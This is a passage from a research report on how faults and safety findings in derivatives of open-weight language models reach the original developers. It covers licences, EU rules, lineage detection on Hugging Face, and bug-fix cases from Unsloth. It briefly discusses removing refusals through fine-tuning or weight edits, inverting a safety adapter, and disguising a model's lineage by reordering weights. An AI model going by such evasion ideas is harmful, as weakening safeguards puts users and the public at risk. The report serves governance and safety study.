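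Dolma did not stay under ImpACT for long either. Ai2's *Making a switch* (2024), published that April, announced the dataset's move to ODC-BY, an open data licence that requires attribution but, unlike ImpACT, does not ask for reports. Researchers had used Dolma in ways that Ai2 had not expected, such as predicting which data closed models had been trained on, and their feedback persuaded Ai2 that they needed a more flexible licence.

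### What other licences ask for

Apache 2.0, which OpenAI chose for gpt-oss, requires people who distribute a modified version to keep the legal notices and mark the files they changed. They do not have to tell the original developer anything. The MIT licence, which DeepSeek chose for its R1 model, requires even less. In its acceptable use policy for Llama 3, Meta asks users to report bugs and risky outputs and lists places to send the reports, but it sets no schedule and does not ask for test results from modified models.

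A stricter licence might not produce much better information. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that AI licence terms are technically difficult to enforce, and they planned to rely mainly on community norms, including publicly naming people who broke the rules on use. Someone who removes safeguards to misuse a model is unlikely to send its developer a report. More careful people might comply, but they can choose a model with fewer conditions instead. Terms can also get lost when people re-upload modified models.

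### Incident duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places duties on "providers" of general-purpose AI models, who are normally the original developers. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) explain in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that providers must supply documentation to certain users of their models. If a model poses "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models, its provider must also evaluate it and protect it against cyberattacks. A Code of Practice sets out some of these duties in more detail.

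Providers of models with systemic risk keep their duties when they publish the weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the Code expects these providers to track and report serious incidents. Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, produced the framework with Z.AI, the Chinese company that develops the GLM models.

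A developer cannot watch for incidents in copies of its model that run on other people's computers, so it depends on others to report them. The Code suggests that providers make it easier for downstream modifiers, among others, to report serious incidents to them or to the authorities. This gives providers a reason to set up a reporting channel, but the suggestion does not cover weaknesses that a modifier finds before anyone has been hurt.

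The Act also requires incident reports for high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job. This duty could apply to a company that builds such a system on a fine-tuned model. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The reports will go to public authorities, so the original developer will not automatically learn of a fault in its model.

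### When a modifier becomes a provider

According to Tse and colleagues, EU rules treat a downstream modifier as a provider once its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This legal test and measures of how close a derivative is to the original can give different results, so responsibility does not necessarily pass to the modifier as the two models diverge.

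The wording of the rule is closer to behavioural distance, measured on the tasks and requests that matter for risk, than to weight distance. A small adapter that removes refusals from a very capable model may significantly increase systemic risk while barely changing the weights or the answers to everyday questions. Months of training on a new language could change the weights much more but add little danger.

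The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 proposed a simpler indicator, the amount of computation. A modifier would normally count as a provider if the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. For full training of the same model, computation is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so if the original developer trained on 15 trillion tokens, the modifier would have to train on more than five trillion to pass the threshold. A fine-tune on one billion tokens would reach one five-thousandth of it.

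Computation is easier to estimate than a change in risk, but it is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Removing refusals takes far too little training to cross the threshold. Merging two models takes no training, even if the result behaves unlike either. A modifier could also use a third of the original computation on data much like the original training data and end up with a fairly similar model.

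Either way, responsibility changes at a threshold, even though modified models diverge from the original gradually. The original developer remains the provider of its own model whether or not a modification crosses the threshold. A modifier who stays below it has none of the provider's duties, and Tse and colleagues say it is still unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes.

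This threshold works badly for feedback. A fault in a close derivative is more likely to exist in the original too, but its maker will seldom cross the threshold. Williams and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that the EU's AI Office expected the rules for general-purpose models to cover very few downstream developers. Those few will tend to have done the most additional training, which makes it harder to tell whether a fault came from the original.

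### The case for and against duties on downstream developers

Governments could instead place duties directly on the people who modify models. Williams and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, examine this option for the EU and the United Kingdom. Their definition of a downstream developer is broader than this report's because it includes people who build tools around a model without changing its weights.

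The main argument for such duties is that modification can undo the effect of rules on original developers. A company may train its model to refuse to help with chemical weapons, and a downstream developer may then train it to comply. Modifications can also increase danger by accident, for example when a legitimate improvement also makes the model more useful for attacks. The original developer cannot foresee every modification, so Williams and colleagues suggest that some downstream developers might have to test for new dangerous capabilities and report risks and incidents.

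However, downstream developers are numerous and scattered around the world, and they range from individuals to large corporations. Rules for all of them would be hard to enforce and might discourage useful work, especially by small firms. Many may also lack the information about the original model that they would need to recognize a risk, in which case a duty to report it would do little.

Governments could regulate only the original developers and require them to reduce the risks of later modification. Original developers are fewer than downstream modifiers and usually have more money. But Williams and colleagues warn that this approach would leave some risks uncovered and might push companies to restrict modification too much. It would also leave regulators unable to step in directly when the original developer's measures fail. The original developer of an open-weight model can forbid a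 modification in the licence but has no technical means of blocking it.

Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance for both original and downstream developers, along with some duties on original developers to reduce modification risks. They would add duties for downstream developers only where those developers can still raise risk to an unacceptable level. This order is sensible if the aim is to limit danger without burdening thousands of harmless projects.

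A legal duty on modifiers to report faults to a regulator would help the original developer only if the regulator passed the reports on with enough technical detail to reproduce the faults. It would also mostly reach modifiers who are willing to identify themselves. Duties on original developers may improve feedback more, because a company that has to reduce modification risks has a reason to look for what modifiers have found. Developers can learn some of this by tampering with their own models before release.

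### Monitoring after release

Tse and colleagues write that once a model is public, its original developer has no central point from which to observe how people use, change or redistribute it. They cite NIST AI 800-4, a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology on the challenges of monitoring deployed AI systems. They call monitoring methods for open-weight models underdeveloped and note that Meta acknowledges this in its own safety framework.

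Tse and colleagues recommend fully releasing models whose risks they consider broadly acceptable even after modification, and monitoring them "via available feedback channels". This works only if channels exist and downstream developers use them, and the evidence on report forms gives little reason to expect that.

Tse and colleagues also suggest several indirect methods, though they accept that these leave much of the models' use invisible. A developer can study how people abuse similar hosted models, test derivatives published by others, or join a system that shares early warnings between organisations. Watermarks and fingerprints, which are hidden signals in a model's outputs or behaviour, may help trace a derivative to its original, but people who control the weights can remove or weaken them.

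An earlier approach was to divide the work among the organisations that handle an open model. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and civil society groups, published guidance on these organisations in 2024. According to Tse and colleagues, it distinguished original developers from those who adapt models, host them or build applications with them, since each can take different measures. This division depends on original developers and application firms exchanging information, because the firm that runs an application can see failures that the developer cannot, and the developer may be the only one who can check the training data for the cause. The Chinese standards committee TC260 has called for closer collaboration between developers of open models and their communities, including on rules for disclosing risks.

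Z.AI has also tried to get feedback before it loses control of the weights. For GLM-5.3, announced in August 2026, the company first let selected security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access and offered the model through an API, which lets other programs use it on the company's servers. It published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Until then, Z.AI could still act on any fault a partner found, as Hugging Face could in its trial of SmolLM.

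Tse and colleagues expect much of the oversight to move to platforms such as Hugging Face, GitHub and ModelScope, a Chinese model repository, once a model's weights are released. These platforms cannot see what people run in private, but they host published derivatives and their model cards, which the original developer can examine without waiting for a report.

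## What public model repositories reveal about derivatives

An original developer has to find the derivatives of its model among about two million others on Hugging Face before it can learn anything from them.

### How many models name their parent

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the metadata and model cards of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. The metadata consists of short tags for the licence, the language, the task and, if the uploader filled it in, the parent, meaning the model that the uploader modified. The researchers used the parent tags to draw family trees. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1 contained 146 derivatives. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, of which five were fine-tunes and 13 were quantised copies. The other 128 descended from two of those fine-tunes, so IBM would miss most of the family if it looked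 only at direct derivatives.

Laufer and colleagues also compared related models by the words in their metadata. Models from the same tree resembled each other more than random pairs did, but two fine-tunes of one parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. This suggests that people who fine-tune models change the descriptions in similar ways, for instance by dropping languages other than English. The comparison doesn't measure differences in weights or behaviour, because two models can have nearly identical tags and answer a dangerous request differently.

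The platform has kept growing. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,142,823 model repositories. Many of these hold image or speech models, and one model can take up several repositories, so the total doesn't equal the number of language-model derivatives.

Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, found that fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face have a tag identifying their parent model. Some of the others were trained from scratch and have no parent, so the share of derivatives without a parent tag is lower than the share of all models without one, and it can't be calculated from the tags alone.

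Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's card was on average about twice as long as its derivative's, and that about 30% of derivatives had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". A card written by software will omit any fault the downstream developer noticed unless the developer adds it. Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67% of models, while Horwitz and colleagues report that more than half have none, which suggests that the two teams counted differently.

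Horwitz and colleagues propose a "Model Atlas", a map of all models and the modifications that link them, in which software would estimate the missing entries. In one test, they used 17,500 models related to Mistral-7B, only 300 of which had a score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. They estimated each missing score by averaging the scores of the model's nearest relatives in the family tree, and describe the estimates as surprisingly accurate.

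Estimating a model's properties by averaging its neighbours in the family tree is riskier for safeguards, because distance in the tree counts modifications but doesn't measure what each one did. A fine-tune that writes poetry and a fine-tune that no longer refuses anything can both be one step from the original, and averaging would give them the same estimated refusal rate.

### Why the order of descent matters

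Suppose users find the same fault in two derivatives, C and D, of one original model. If their makers fine-tuned the original separately and on different data, the two reports are independent evidence, and the original is a likely source. But if D's maker started from C, a single mistake in C's training could explain both cases, and the original may be sound.

The outputs of two models can show that they are related. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) ran an existing output-based test on 160 true pairs of original and derivative. The test detected 146 of them and raised one false alarm among 2,400 unrelated pairs. Such a test may be enough for an original developer that wants to know whether an unlabelled model descends from its own.

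But the test cannot show which model came first because, as *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) explains, the similarity between two models' outputs stays the same when you swap the models. The same is true of weight distance if it measures only the size of the difference. Upload dates help only if people publish models in the order they made them.

### Witness Overlap step by step

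Suppose one of two models, X and Y, was derived from the other. Li and colleagues determine which is the parent by using a third model from the same family, which they call the witness. The test has six steps.

1. Choose a witness, W, with the same architecture and the same original model.
2. For each weight matrix, subtract X from Y and X from W. The results are two changes that both start at X.
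3. Calculate the cosine of the angle between the two changes. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
4. Average the cosines over the matrices, leaving out those that handle the vocabulary and those that only rescale values.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 starting from Y.
6. Pick the model with the lower average as the parent.

The test works because separate fine-tunes usually change the weights in unrelated directions. Let the parent be P, the child P + u and the witness P + w. Seen from the parent, the two changes are u and w, and the cosine between them, ρ, is usually close to zero. Seen from the child, the way back to the parent is −u and the way to the witness is w − u. Both contain −u, so they partly line up. If λ is the size of u divided by the size of w, the two cosines are

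from the parent: ρ

from the child: (λ − ρ) / √(λ² + 1 − 2λρ)

When the two fine-tunes have changed the weights by equal amounts in unrelated directions, λ is 1 and ρ is 0, so the parent's cosine is 0 and the child's is 0.71. In Li and colleagues' data, the averages were 0.023 for the parent and 0.553 for the child.

The child's cosine is higher whenever ρ is less than λ/2, because the three models form a triangle and the widest angle in a triangle is opposite the longest side. For a single matrix, the test therefore picks whichever of X and Y is closer to the witness. The parent is usually closer, because the child has moved away from the parent in its own direction.

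### Accuracy on fine-tunes, merges and quantised copies

Li and colleagues tested the method on 176 language models in 16 families, uploaded by more than 80 organisations. With one witness, it ordered 95.3% of parent-child pairs correctly. Two earlier methods, which use only statistics of each model's own weights, ordered 76.9% and 74.4% correctly. The evaluation took about eight hours on one graphics processor.

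| Derivative | Correct with one witness | Correct with all witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes, including those trained on preferences | 95.3% | 99.4% |
| Merges of two derivatives from one family | 95.7–97.0% | 97.5–100% |
| All models in the family rounded to 8 bits | 97.0% | 100% (37 pairs) |
| Only the child rounded to 8 bits | 99.25% | 100% (65 pairs) |

The figures for merges cover two versions of the test, and the other figures cover only the cosine version. The second version, which compares only the 16 strongest directions of each change, found the original model in all 16 families, compared with 15 for the cosine version.

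The test can show that a merge descends from the family's original model, but it can't identify the models that were combined to make it. That limits the test's use for feedback, because a fault in the merge may have come from any of those models.

The quantisation results also need care. Li and colleagues rounded the weights of models that had already been fine-tuned, so most of the difference from the parent still came from training. Quantising the original without training it changes the weights much less, and such a copy should be harder to place with this method. The team also tested only 8-bit rounding, while people often share 4-bit copies.

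### Where the method stops working

The test is less reliable when the child's change is very small, even if that change comes from training. If the child's change is a tenth as large as the witness's (λ = 0.1), the test gives the wrong answer when ρ exceeds 0.05, compared with 0.5 for changes of equal size. The parent and child are then almost equally far from the witness, so a slight accidental overlap between the two fine-tunes can decide the result. Fine-tuning the child and witness on similar data can also cause errors, because their changes point in similar directions.

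The models must be close enough to share an architecture and have matching weights in matching places, but a derivative with moderate extra training is easier to place than one that has barely changed. More witnesses help with many of the difficult cases. With one witness, the cosine version made 73 errors, 34 of them in a single family, SmolLM2-135M.

If a family has only two known members, there is no third model to serve as a witness, and Li and colleagues advise giving no answer. An original developer could in principle create a witness by fine-tuning its model once. The method also does not cover merges across families. It is less accurate at telling a parent and child from two siblings, averaging 82.4% over the two kinds of pair. A developer would need this distinction to decide whether two reports of a fault are independent.

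Li and colleagues used the parent models that uploaders had declared on Hugging Face as the correct answers. The test therefore agrees well with honest labels, but that does not necessarily mean it works on models whose makers left the parent out. They did not test it on deliberately disguised models. Someone could disguise a model by reordering the hidden units of each layer, which would make subtracting one model's weights from another's meaningless.

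### What happens to safety in documented fine-tunes

A developer that finds a derivative can download its weights and test them. Han and Takahashi, outside researchers at Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, did this in *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026). They started with four small original models that had many derivatives: Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B, Qwen3-1.7B and a distilled DeepSeek model. About 2,700 models on Hugging Face had tags naming one of the four as their origin.

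A keyword search cut these to about 1,300. A language model then checked whether each model card described the task, the training method, the data and safety. Han and Takahashi read the best-documented cards themselves and picked three or four varied derivatives of each original model, including some whose makers had deliberately weakened the safeguards. They kept only the Llama and Qwen families for the main study, which left 14 models including the originals.

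They gave these models prompts from 15 public tests and scored them from 0 to 100 on harmful requests, help with cyberattacks, needless refusal of harmless requests, and general ability. A higher score is better in all four categories. Three other language models judged the answers by majority vote.

On harmful requests, the Llama original scored 55.8 and the models derived from it averaged 50.9, a loss of 4.9 points. But Han and Takahashi's average includes the Llama base model, the version from before instruction training. The original was derived from that model, and Meta added the safeguards later, so the base model could not have lost them. Without it, the seven actual derivatives lost an average of 3.1 points. One of them, Aegis-SFT-DPO, lost 14.2, and the other six lost about 1.3 on average.

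The four Qwen derivatives scored an average of 0.7 points better than the original on harmful requests, but their results varied widely. A coding model lost 13.5 points, and a model trained to call outside software gained 18.5. Fine-tuning did not simply weaken refusals in this family, since all four derivatives refused harmless requests more often than the original did, which lowered their scores on those requests by an average of 20.1 points.

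One result casts doubt on how much the scores can detect. A Llama derivative whose maker had edited the weights to remove refusals scored only 1.9 points lower than the original on harmful requests. The original may have refused so rarely that removing refusals made little difference, or the scoring may have missed the difference. All three judges agreed on only 22.4% of the answers, and Han and Takahashi treat the sizes of the changes as rough indications.

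They also compared safety with two measures of closeness to the original in 20 models, including some larger ones. The first was weight distance in one middle layer. The second was how far fine-tuning had turned the model's refusal direction, the pattern of internal activity that separates harmful from harmless requests. Both were at most weakly associated with the total drop across the four scores. The Qwen coding model had kept almost the same refusal direction as its original, yet its scores fell more than those of any other Qwen derivative. The comparison isn't conclusive, since it covered only 20 models and measured weight distance in one layer, but it gives developers little reason to skip a derivative because its weights look similar.

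### A patch made from the original

Han and Takahashi then tried to restore what the derivatives had lost. They ran the original on harmful and harmless prompts, recorded its internal activity at the end of each prompt, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction v. Their patch changes a weight matrix W in the derivative by

ΔW = λ v (vᵀW)

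Here λ sets the strength of the patch. At 0.2, the value for the small models, the patch makes the component of the matrix's output along v 20% larger and leaves the rest unchanged. The update is rank-1, so it fits in a small adapter file. The researchers calculated the directions once for each original model, one per layer in the main version, and added the same adapter to all its derivatives without further training.

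The patch raised the Llama models' score on harmful requests by 8.5 points, to above the original's. On average across all four scores, the patch recovered 2.3 of the 4.2 points lost. It also raised the Qwen models' score on harmful requests by 3.5 points, although they had lost nothing there on average.

Three of the Llama derivatives got worse overall with the patch, and the side effects grew at a larger scale. Derivatives of a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters scored 5.6 points better on harmful requests but 7.6 points worse on needless refusals. The researchers calculated the direction from other prompts in the same 15 tests, so the patch may help less with unfamiliar requests. They warn that someone could use the same kind of adapter to weaken the safeguards.

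A downstream developer can use this patch without contacting the original developer. The measurements taken before patching are probably more useful to the original developer, because they show which kinds of fine-tuning coincide with which losses.

### Fourteen models out of 2,700

Han and Takahashi warn that they chose models from a list filtered by documentation, "not a random hub sample", and that their averages do not estimate how often fine-tuning weakens safety across Hugging Face. It is unclear which way this selection biases the averages, because people who write good model cards may also train more carefully, but the researchers deliberately included models with weakened safeguards.

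An original developer could do better by drawing derivatives at random from its own model's family tree. With a random sample of 400, the measured share that fails a given safety test would usually be within five percentage points of the true share. This estimate would cover only public derivatives with a known parent. A developer concerned mainly with harm would also want to test popular derivatives separately, since a random sample would consist mostly of models that hardly anyone uses.

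Repository counts can also mislead because people copy each other's work. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of repositories from January 2024 to early March 2026, reports that each model modified to remove refusals had been repackaged an average of 2.4 times. A developer who counts every copy as a separate discovery will overestimate how many people have found a way around its safeguards. The copies still affect how widely the model spreads, because deleting one leaves the others online.

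### Use restrictions disappear along the lineage

Some original developers forbid certain uses of their models and require anyone who passes on a derivative to repeat the restriction. Repositories let them check whether this happens. Laufer and colleagues examined 320,065 pairs of parent and derivative models and found that the licences differed in 15% of them. Most of the changes were from restrictive licences to looser ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, bans some uses and requires people to pass the agreement on, but when a derivative of a Gemma model had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such terms.

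Xu and colleagues found that public evidence of use restrictions has a half-life of 1.31 derivation steps, where a step is one modification such as a fine-tune or a merge. At that rate, 59% of the evidence remains after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three. Beyond seven generations, at least 80% of descendants lack sufficient evidence.

The restriction may still be legally binding after the notice is gone, but someone who downloads the fourth model in a chain is unlikely to know about it. Requests for feedback, such as the one in Meta's policy for Llama 3, can get lost in the same way.

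The loss is greater when a model becomes part of an application. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traced chains from datasets through models to software on GitHub, and found that licences written specifically for machine learning were kept in only 4.2% of the steps from model to application. Ordinary users also start to encounter the model's faults at this point.

Software can find some of these breaks. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) describes rules that compare each licence in a lineage with the next and flag, for instance, a licence with behavioural restrictions followed by one without them. The rules need a known lineage, so they work best on well-documented models.

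### Safety cards and the problem of self-reports

Better documentation of derivatives would leave the original developer with less to reconstruct. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a model card, and 75.2% included fields about safety. A model's popularity did not predict how much its card covered safety and governance, which depended more on the company that wrote it. The study measured coverage by counting keywords, so a card that repeated a vague warning could score well.

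Many of the warnings were vague. A card might state that the model "may generate harmful content" without explaining what the developer had tested or under what conditions the safeguards failed. Chae and colleagues propose a standard "safety card" that would list the models a derivative came from, any training data generated by other models, and the source of its safety training. It would also describe known failures and how the model behaved under realistic attempts at misuse.

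Such a card could help an original developer trace a fault. If several derivatives failed in the same way and their cards listed different training data, the developer would have good reason to test its own model. If the cards all listed the same dataset, the developer might check that dataset first. But the template makes numerical safety tests optional, and the developer needs results from the same test to compare derivatives.

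Developers write these cards about their own models, so they have reasons to publish good results and leave out bad ones. They may also practise "safetywashing", creating an appearance of safety with measurements that have little to do with it. Chae and colleagues accept that any self-report has this weakness. They suggest outside audits, checks by the platforms and independent community tests, and argue that selective disclosure becomes harder if cards, use policies and licences have to agree.

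Checks would catch some false claims, but a downstream developer can also leave out a weakness because nobody has measured it. Someone who removes refusals on purpose may be more forthcoming. Safety cards would therefore probably reveal deliberate changes better than accidental ones.

Chae and colleagues also discuss the argument, which critics have made about nutrition labels and privacy notices, that compulsory disclosure burdens the people who write it and seldom helps those who read it. They reply that the readers of model cards are technically skilled. This addresses the benefit to readers better than the burden on writers. Having skilled readers does not reduce the work for a volunteer who uploads a fine-tune, and many volunteers already let their software write the card.

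### What stays out of view

A developer that watches repositories can count public derivatives, work out much of their lineage and test their weights, but it sees only what people choose to upload. Horwitz and colleagues believe that companies and research labs hold many more private models than there are public ones. The private ones probably include many of the derivatives in commercial products, where customers run into faults.

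Weights also reveal little about intent. A derivative that answers dangerous questions may come from someone who wanted that result, or from a company that weakened the model's refusals by accident while training it on harmless customer-service dialogues. The original developer might respond to the first case by making it harder to deliberately remove refusals, and to the second by publishing advice on safer fine-tuning.

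Training data would often settle the question, but according to *Don't Trust the Label*, only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets in their metadata. Without the data, the original developer can subtract its own weights from the derivative's to see which layers changed, but not which examples changed them. It has to ask the downstream developer whether they noticed the failure, tried to repair it, or abandoned an earlier version that was worse.

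## Cases in which a downstream finding reached the developer

Discussion threads, release notes and technical papers sometimes record what happened to a downstream finding after publication. The clearest successes are those in which the original developer acknowledges the outside source. In other cases, the developer makes a matching change without naming a source, or has no known response. Ignored reports are less well documented than accepted ones because people publicize the fixes that a large company adopts.

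### Eight faults in Gemma

Two brothers, Daniel and Michael Han, develop Unsloth, a free software package for fine-tuning models with less memory. Google released its first Gemma models in February 2024. Within about two weeks, the brothers had compared five separately written programs for running the same Gemma weights and found that they disagreed. *Fixing All Gemma Bugs* (Han and Han, 2024) lists eight faults in the programs and documentation, and none in the weights.

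One serious fault came from rounding. Gemma tracks the order of tokens in a text by numbering them. Some programs stored these numbers in bfloat16, which saves memory by keeping only eight significant binary digits. Between 4,096 and 8,192, bfloat16 can represent only every 32nd whole number, so positions 8,190 and 8,191 both became 8,192. Daniel Han said this "destroyed" fine-tunes on very long texts.

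Another fault involved GELU, a function that each layer of Gemma applies. Google's own version of the model used an approximation of GELU, but most other programs used the exact formula, so their calculations differed slightly from those used to train the weights. Users could also cause a very high error at the start of fine-tuning by omitting the marker that opens a text.

Daniel Han reported that the corrections together cut the numerical error from about 10,000 to 100 on his scale, mainly for long inputs. This error measures disagreement in the calculations, so it does not show how much fine-tuned models improved.

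Google acknowledged the findings in a Hugging Face thread titled *Dont download, google scuttled this model*, where a user had reposted them. Surya, a member of the Gemma team, praised Daniel Han's "excellent work" and wrote that the two had been in touch over the previous few weeks and that the team was pushing fixes for all the issues. One correction had already reached Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used model library, by the time the brothers published their list.

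Surya also explained that the faults mainly affected fine-tuning, and that most did not affect people who only ran Google's finished models. This may be why Google had missed them. When someone in the thread asked for an example of training on Nvidia chips, Surya replied that the team had done all its internal development on TPUs, Google's own chips. Outsiders who trained the model on Nvidia chips were therefore using it in a setting that Google had hardly tried.

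Other people besides the Han brothers noticed the problem. Ecosyste.ms' *google/gemma_pytorch issues and pull requests* lists the reports and proposed changes for one of Google's Gemma programs. Just before Daniel Han's proposed GELU correction, it lists an issue reporting that the program was inconsistent with another Google version, and two proposed changes to make the versions match.

The list also gives some idea of what happens to less prominent reports. Of its 42 issues, 37 were closed, but a closed issue may be solved, abandoned or a duplicate. One of the five open issues came from a user who could not reproduce Gemma's published results on a mathematics test. Ten months later it was still labelled as awaiting an internal response. Four issue titles mention fine-tuning. Three are requests for help, and the fourth describes a training run whose error measure kept becoming an invalid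 number.

### Later versions of Gemma

When Google released Gemma 2, Unsloth proposed two more corrections to the official code. Unsloth attributed the faults to differences between training on TPUs and on the GPUs that most outsiders use. Ecosyste.ms lists Daniel Han's proposal as closed, followed by one with almost the same title from the contributor who had proposed adding support for Gemma 2. The second title describes the change as "similar to" something in a Google repository. Google may therefore have rewritten the fix instead of merging Han's version, but the list does not show which changes were merged.

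The brothers again found faults in the training of Gemma 4. Unsloth's *Gemma 4 Fine-tuning Guide* calls them "universal" and says they did not originate in Unsloth's software. Unsloth's *v0.1.36 beta* release note describes one that raised the training error to 300–400 when it should have been 10–15. According to the note, Gemma 4 training now worked properly only in Unsloth.

Google is not known to have responded to the Gemma 4 findings. A company that maintains a fine-tuning package has a commercial reason to find faults quickly and to advertise that its package has the fixes first. Google can read the public code, but users of other libraries do not benefit until Google or those libraries' maintainers copy the fixes.

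### Microsoft tests a repair to Phi-4

The record for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, is more complete because Microsoft tested the fix in public. On 10 January 2025, two days after the weights appeared on Hugging Face, *Phi-4 Finetuning + Bug Fixes* (Daniel and Michael Han, 2025) reported four faults in the files that come with the weights.

Phi-4's tokeniser settings used the same marker to open, end and pad a text. Padding fills short training examples up to a common length, and training software normally ignores it when calculating the error. If the padding marker also ends the text, the software ignores the ending too, so the fine-tuned model may never learn to stop. The settings also named the wrong ending marker for chat, which left stray markers in the output. Willison (2025), in *Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth*, independently confirmed the stray markers, which he had seen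 in his own experiments a few days earlier without knowing the cause.

Microsoft staff opened a proposed change on Hugging Face under the title *Suggested tokenizer changes by Unsloth.ai*. A staff member thanked Daniel Han for the explanation and said that the team was running extra tests to make sure the model lost no ability. Another user asked whether changing the markers after training might cause premature stopping or incoherent text. The staff member replied that Microsoft was testing for this because one of the old markers had appeared in pre-training. The tests were under way by 15 January, and Microsoft later merged the change.

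The benefit is harder to measure than the speed. The Han brothers reported that their version of Phi-4 scored as well as or better than Microsoft's on a public leaderboard, but they had also converted the model to Llama's architecture, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the four repairs. They also relied on favourable reports from Reddit users. The stray markers Willison reported are better evidence that the fault was real.

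The Phi-4 faults were unusually easy to trace, confirm and fix. The brothers found them while preparing the original model for fine-tuning, so they did not have to check whether a derivative's training had caused them. Microsoft could confirm the faults by reading a few lines of text. Users could install the fix without downloading new weights, although anyone who had already fine-tuned Phi-4 with the wrong padding might have had to retrain.

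### Mixed responses on gpt-oss

OpenAI trained gpt-oss to write in a format called Harmony, which puts the model's reasoning, its requests to outside tools and its final answers in separate channels. OpenAI published software that produces this format, but most programs that run the model use a chat template instead. Unsloth's *gpt-oss* guide lists differences between the two outputs, including extra line breaks and unwanted backslashes in tool requests.

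Unsloth also claims in the guide that some of its fixes went into OpenAI's official model, and links to a change on the gpt-oss-20b page. That change, *Update chat_template.jinja* (Gallouédec, 2025), dates from 9 August 2025, four days after the model's release. It only moved one blank line, so that the line followed the application developer's instructions whether or not tools came next. The record of the change credits Quentin Gallouédec and does not mention Unsloth, so the case counts as unattributed. The only evidence that OpenAI took several fixes is Unsloth's own claim.

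OpenAI did credit an outsider in a discussion of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. A user who was fine-tuning it argued that the template put the wrong marker after earlier answers in a conversation. An OpenAI employee replied that the template was right and the company's written guide was wrong. The employee told the user he had "spotted a mistake" and linked to a correction. The user's diagnosis was wrong, but his report was useful because it exposed a conflict between two official sources.

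The same user also asked in that discussion how to fine-tune on long conversations without wasting most of the data, but no answer from OpenAI is visible. Another participant reported that a settings file lacked a stop marker, so the model kept writing after it had requested a tool. There is no visible reply from OpenAI to that report or to a later request that it review a change to the Harmony software.

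OpenAI has not visibly replied to a report on the smaller model, although the report includes a proposed fix and measurements. The default template lists the "commentary" channel, which the model uses to call tools, even when a request offers no tools. The person who reported this removed the channel and ran a standard test of tool use, with the tools described in ordinary text. Accuracy on simple Python tasks rose from 1.8% to 36.6%, and on simple Java tasks from 18.0% to 60.5%. On questions where the right response was to use no tool, accuracy fell from 99.9% to 93.8%.

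The report overstates the problem by claiming that the fault breaks the model on "nearly every" task without tools, since all the measurements come from one test of tool use. But it names the fault, proposes a small repair and includes a result that got worse. The person who reported it does not mention fine-tuning and may just have been running the model. The only visible reply is from another user, who worried that the change would make it harder to reuse stored computations.

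### Longer inputs for LLaMA

A method for making models read longer texts spread much further than any of these repairs. Meta trained the first LLaMA models on texts of up to 2,048 tokens, and they worked badly beyond that length. LLaMA keeps track of word order with rotary position embeddings, which rotate each pair of numbers in part of a token's internal representation by an angle that depends on its position:

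angle = m × b^(−2i/d)

Here m is the token's position, i is the number of the pair (starting at 0), d is the length of the list of numbers, and b is a constant called the base, which Meta had set to 10,000. The first pair rotates quickly and the last very slowly. Past position 2,048, the slow pairs reach angles that never occurred in training.

In June 2023 a pseudonymous hobbyist called kaiokendev, on a blog about training a LLaMA adapter called SuperHOT, described a way to make the model handle longer text than it was trained on by scaling down the tokens' position numbers. Dividing each position by four, for example, gives position 8,000 the angles that normally encode position 2,000, which occurred in its training. A short period of fine-tuning then adapts the model to the narrower gaps between tokens.

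Researchers at Meta published the same idea within days of kaiokendev. In *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Positional Interpolation*, Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) extended the context window of LLaMA models to 32,768 tokens within 1,000 steps of fine-tuning. They wrote that they had learned of kaiokendev's work just before releasing their own, and described it as concurrent. They noted reports on Reddit and GitHub that the method seemed to work with low-rank adapters. If their account is accurate, Meta did not get the idea from kaiokendev.

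Bowen Peng, who posted on r/LocalLLaMA as bloc97, then suggested changing the base instead of the position. To stretch the input by a factor s, he set the new base to

b' = b × s^(d/(d−2))

With s = 4 and d = 128, the base rises from 10,000 to about 40,900. The slowest pair then rotates exactly four times more slowly, while the fastest rotates as before, so the model can still distinguish neighbouring tokens. The change worked to some extent without fine-tuning.

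Meta also raised the base, to one million for Code Llama, its programming model of August 2023. Xiong and colleagues at Meta noted in *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models* (2023) that people on r/LocalLLaMA had suggested raising the base at about the same time. This again acknowledges parallel work, so it is weak evidence that Meta learned the method from people modifying its model.

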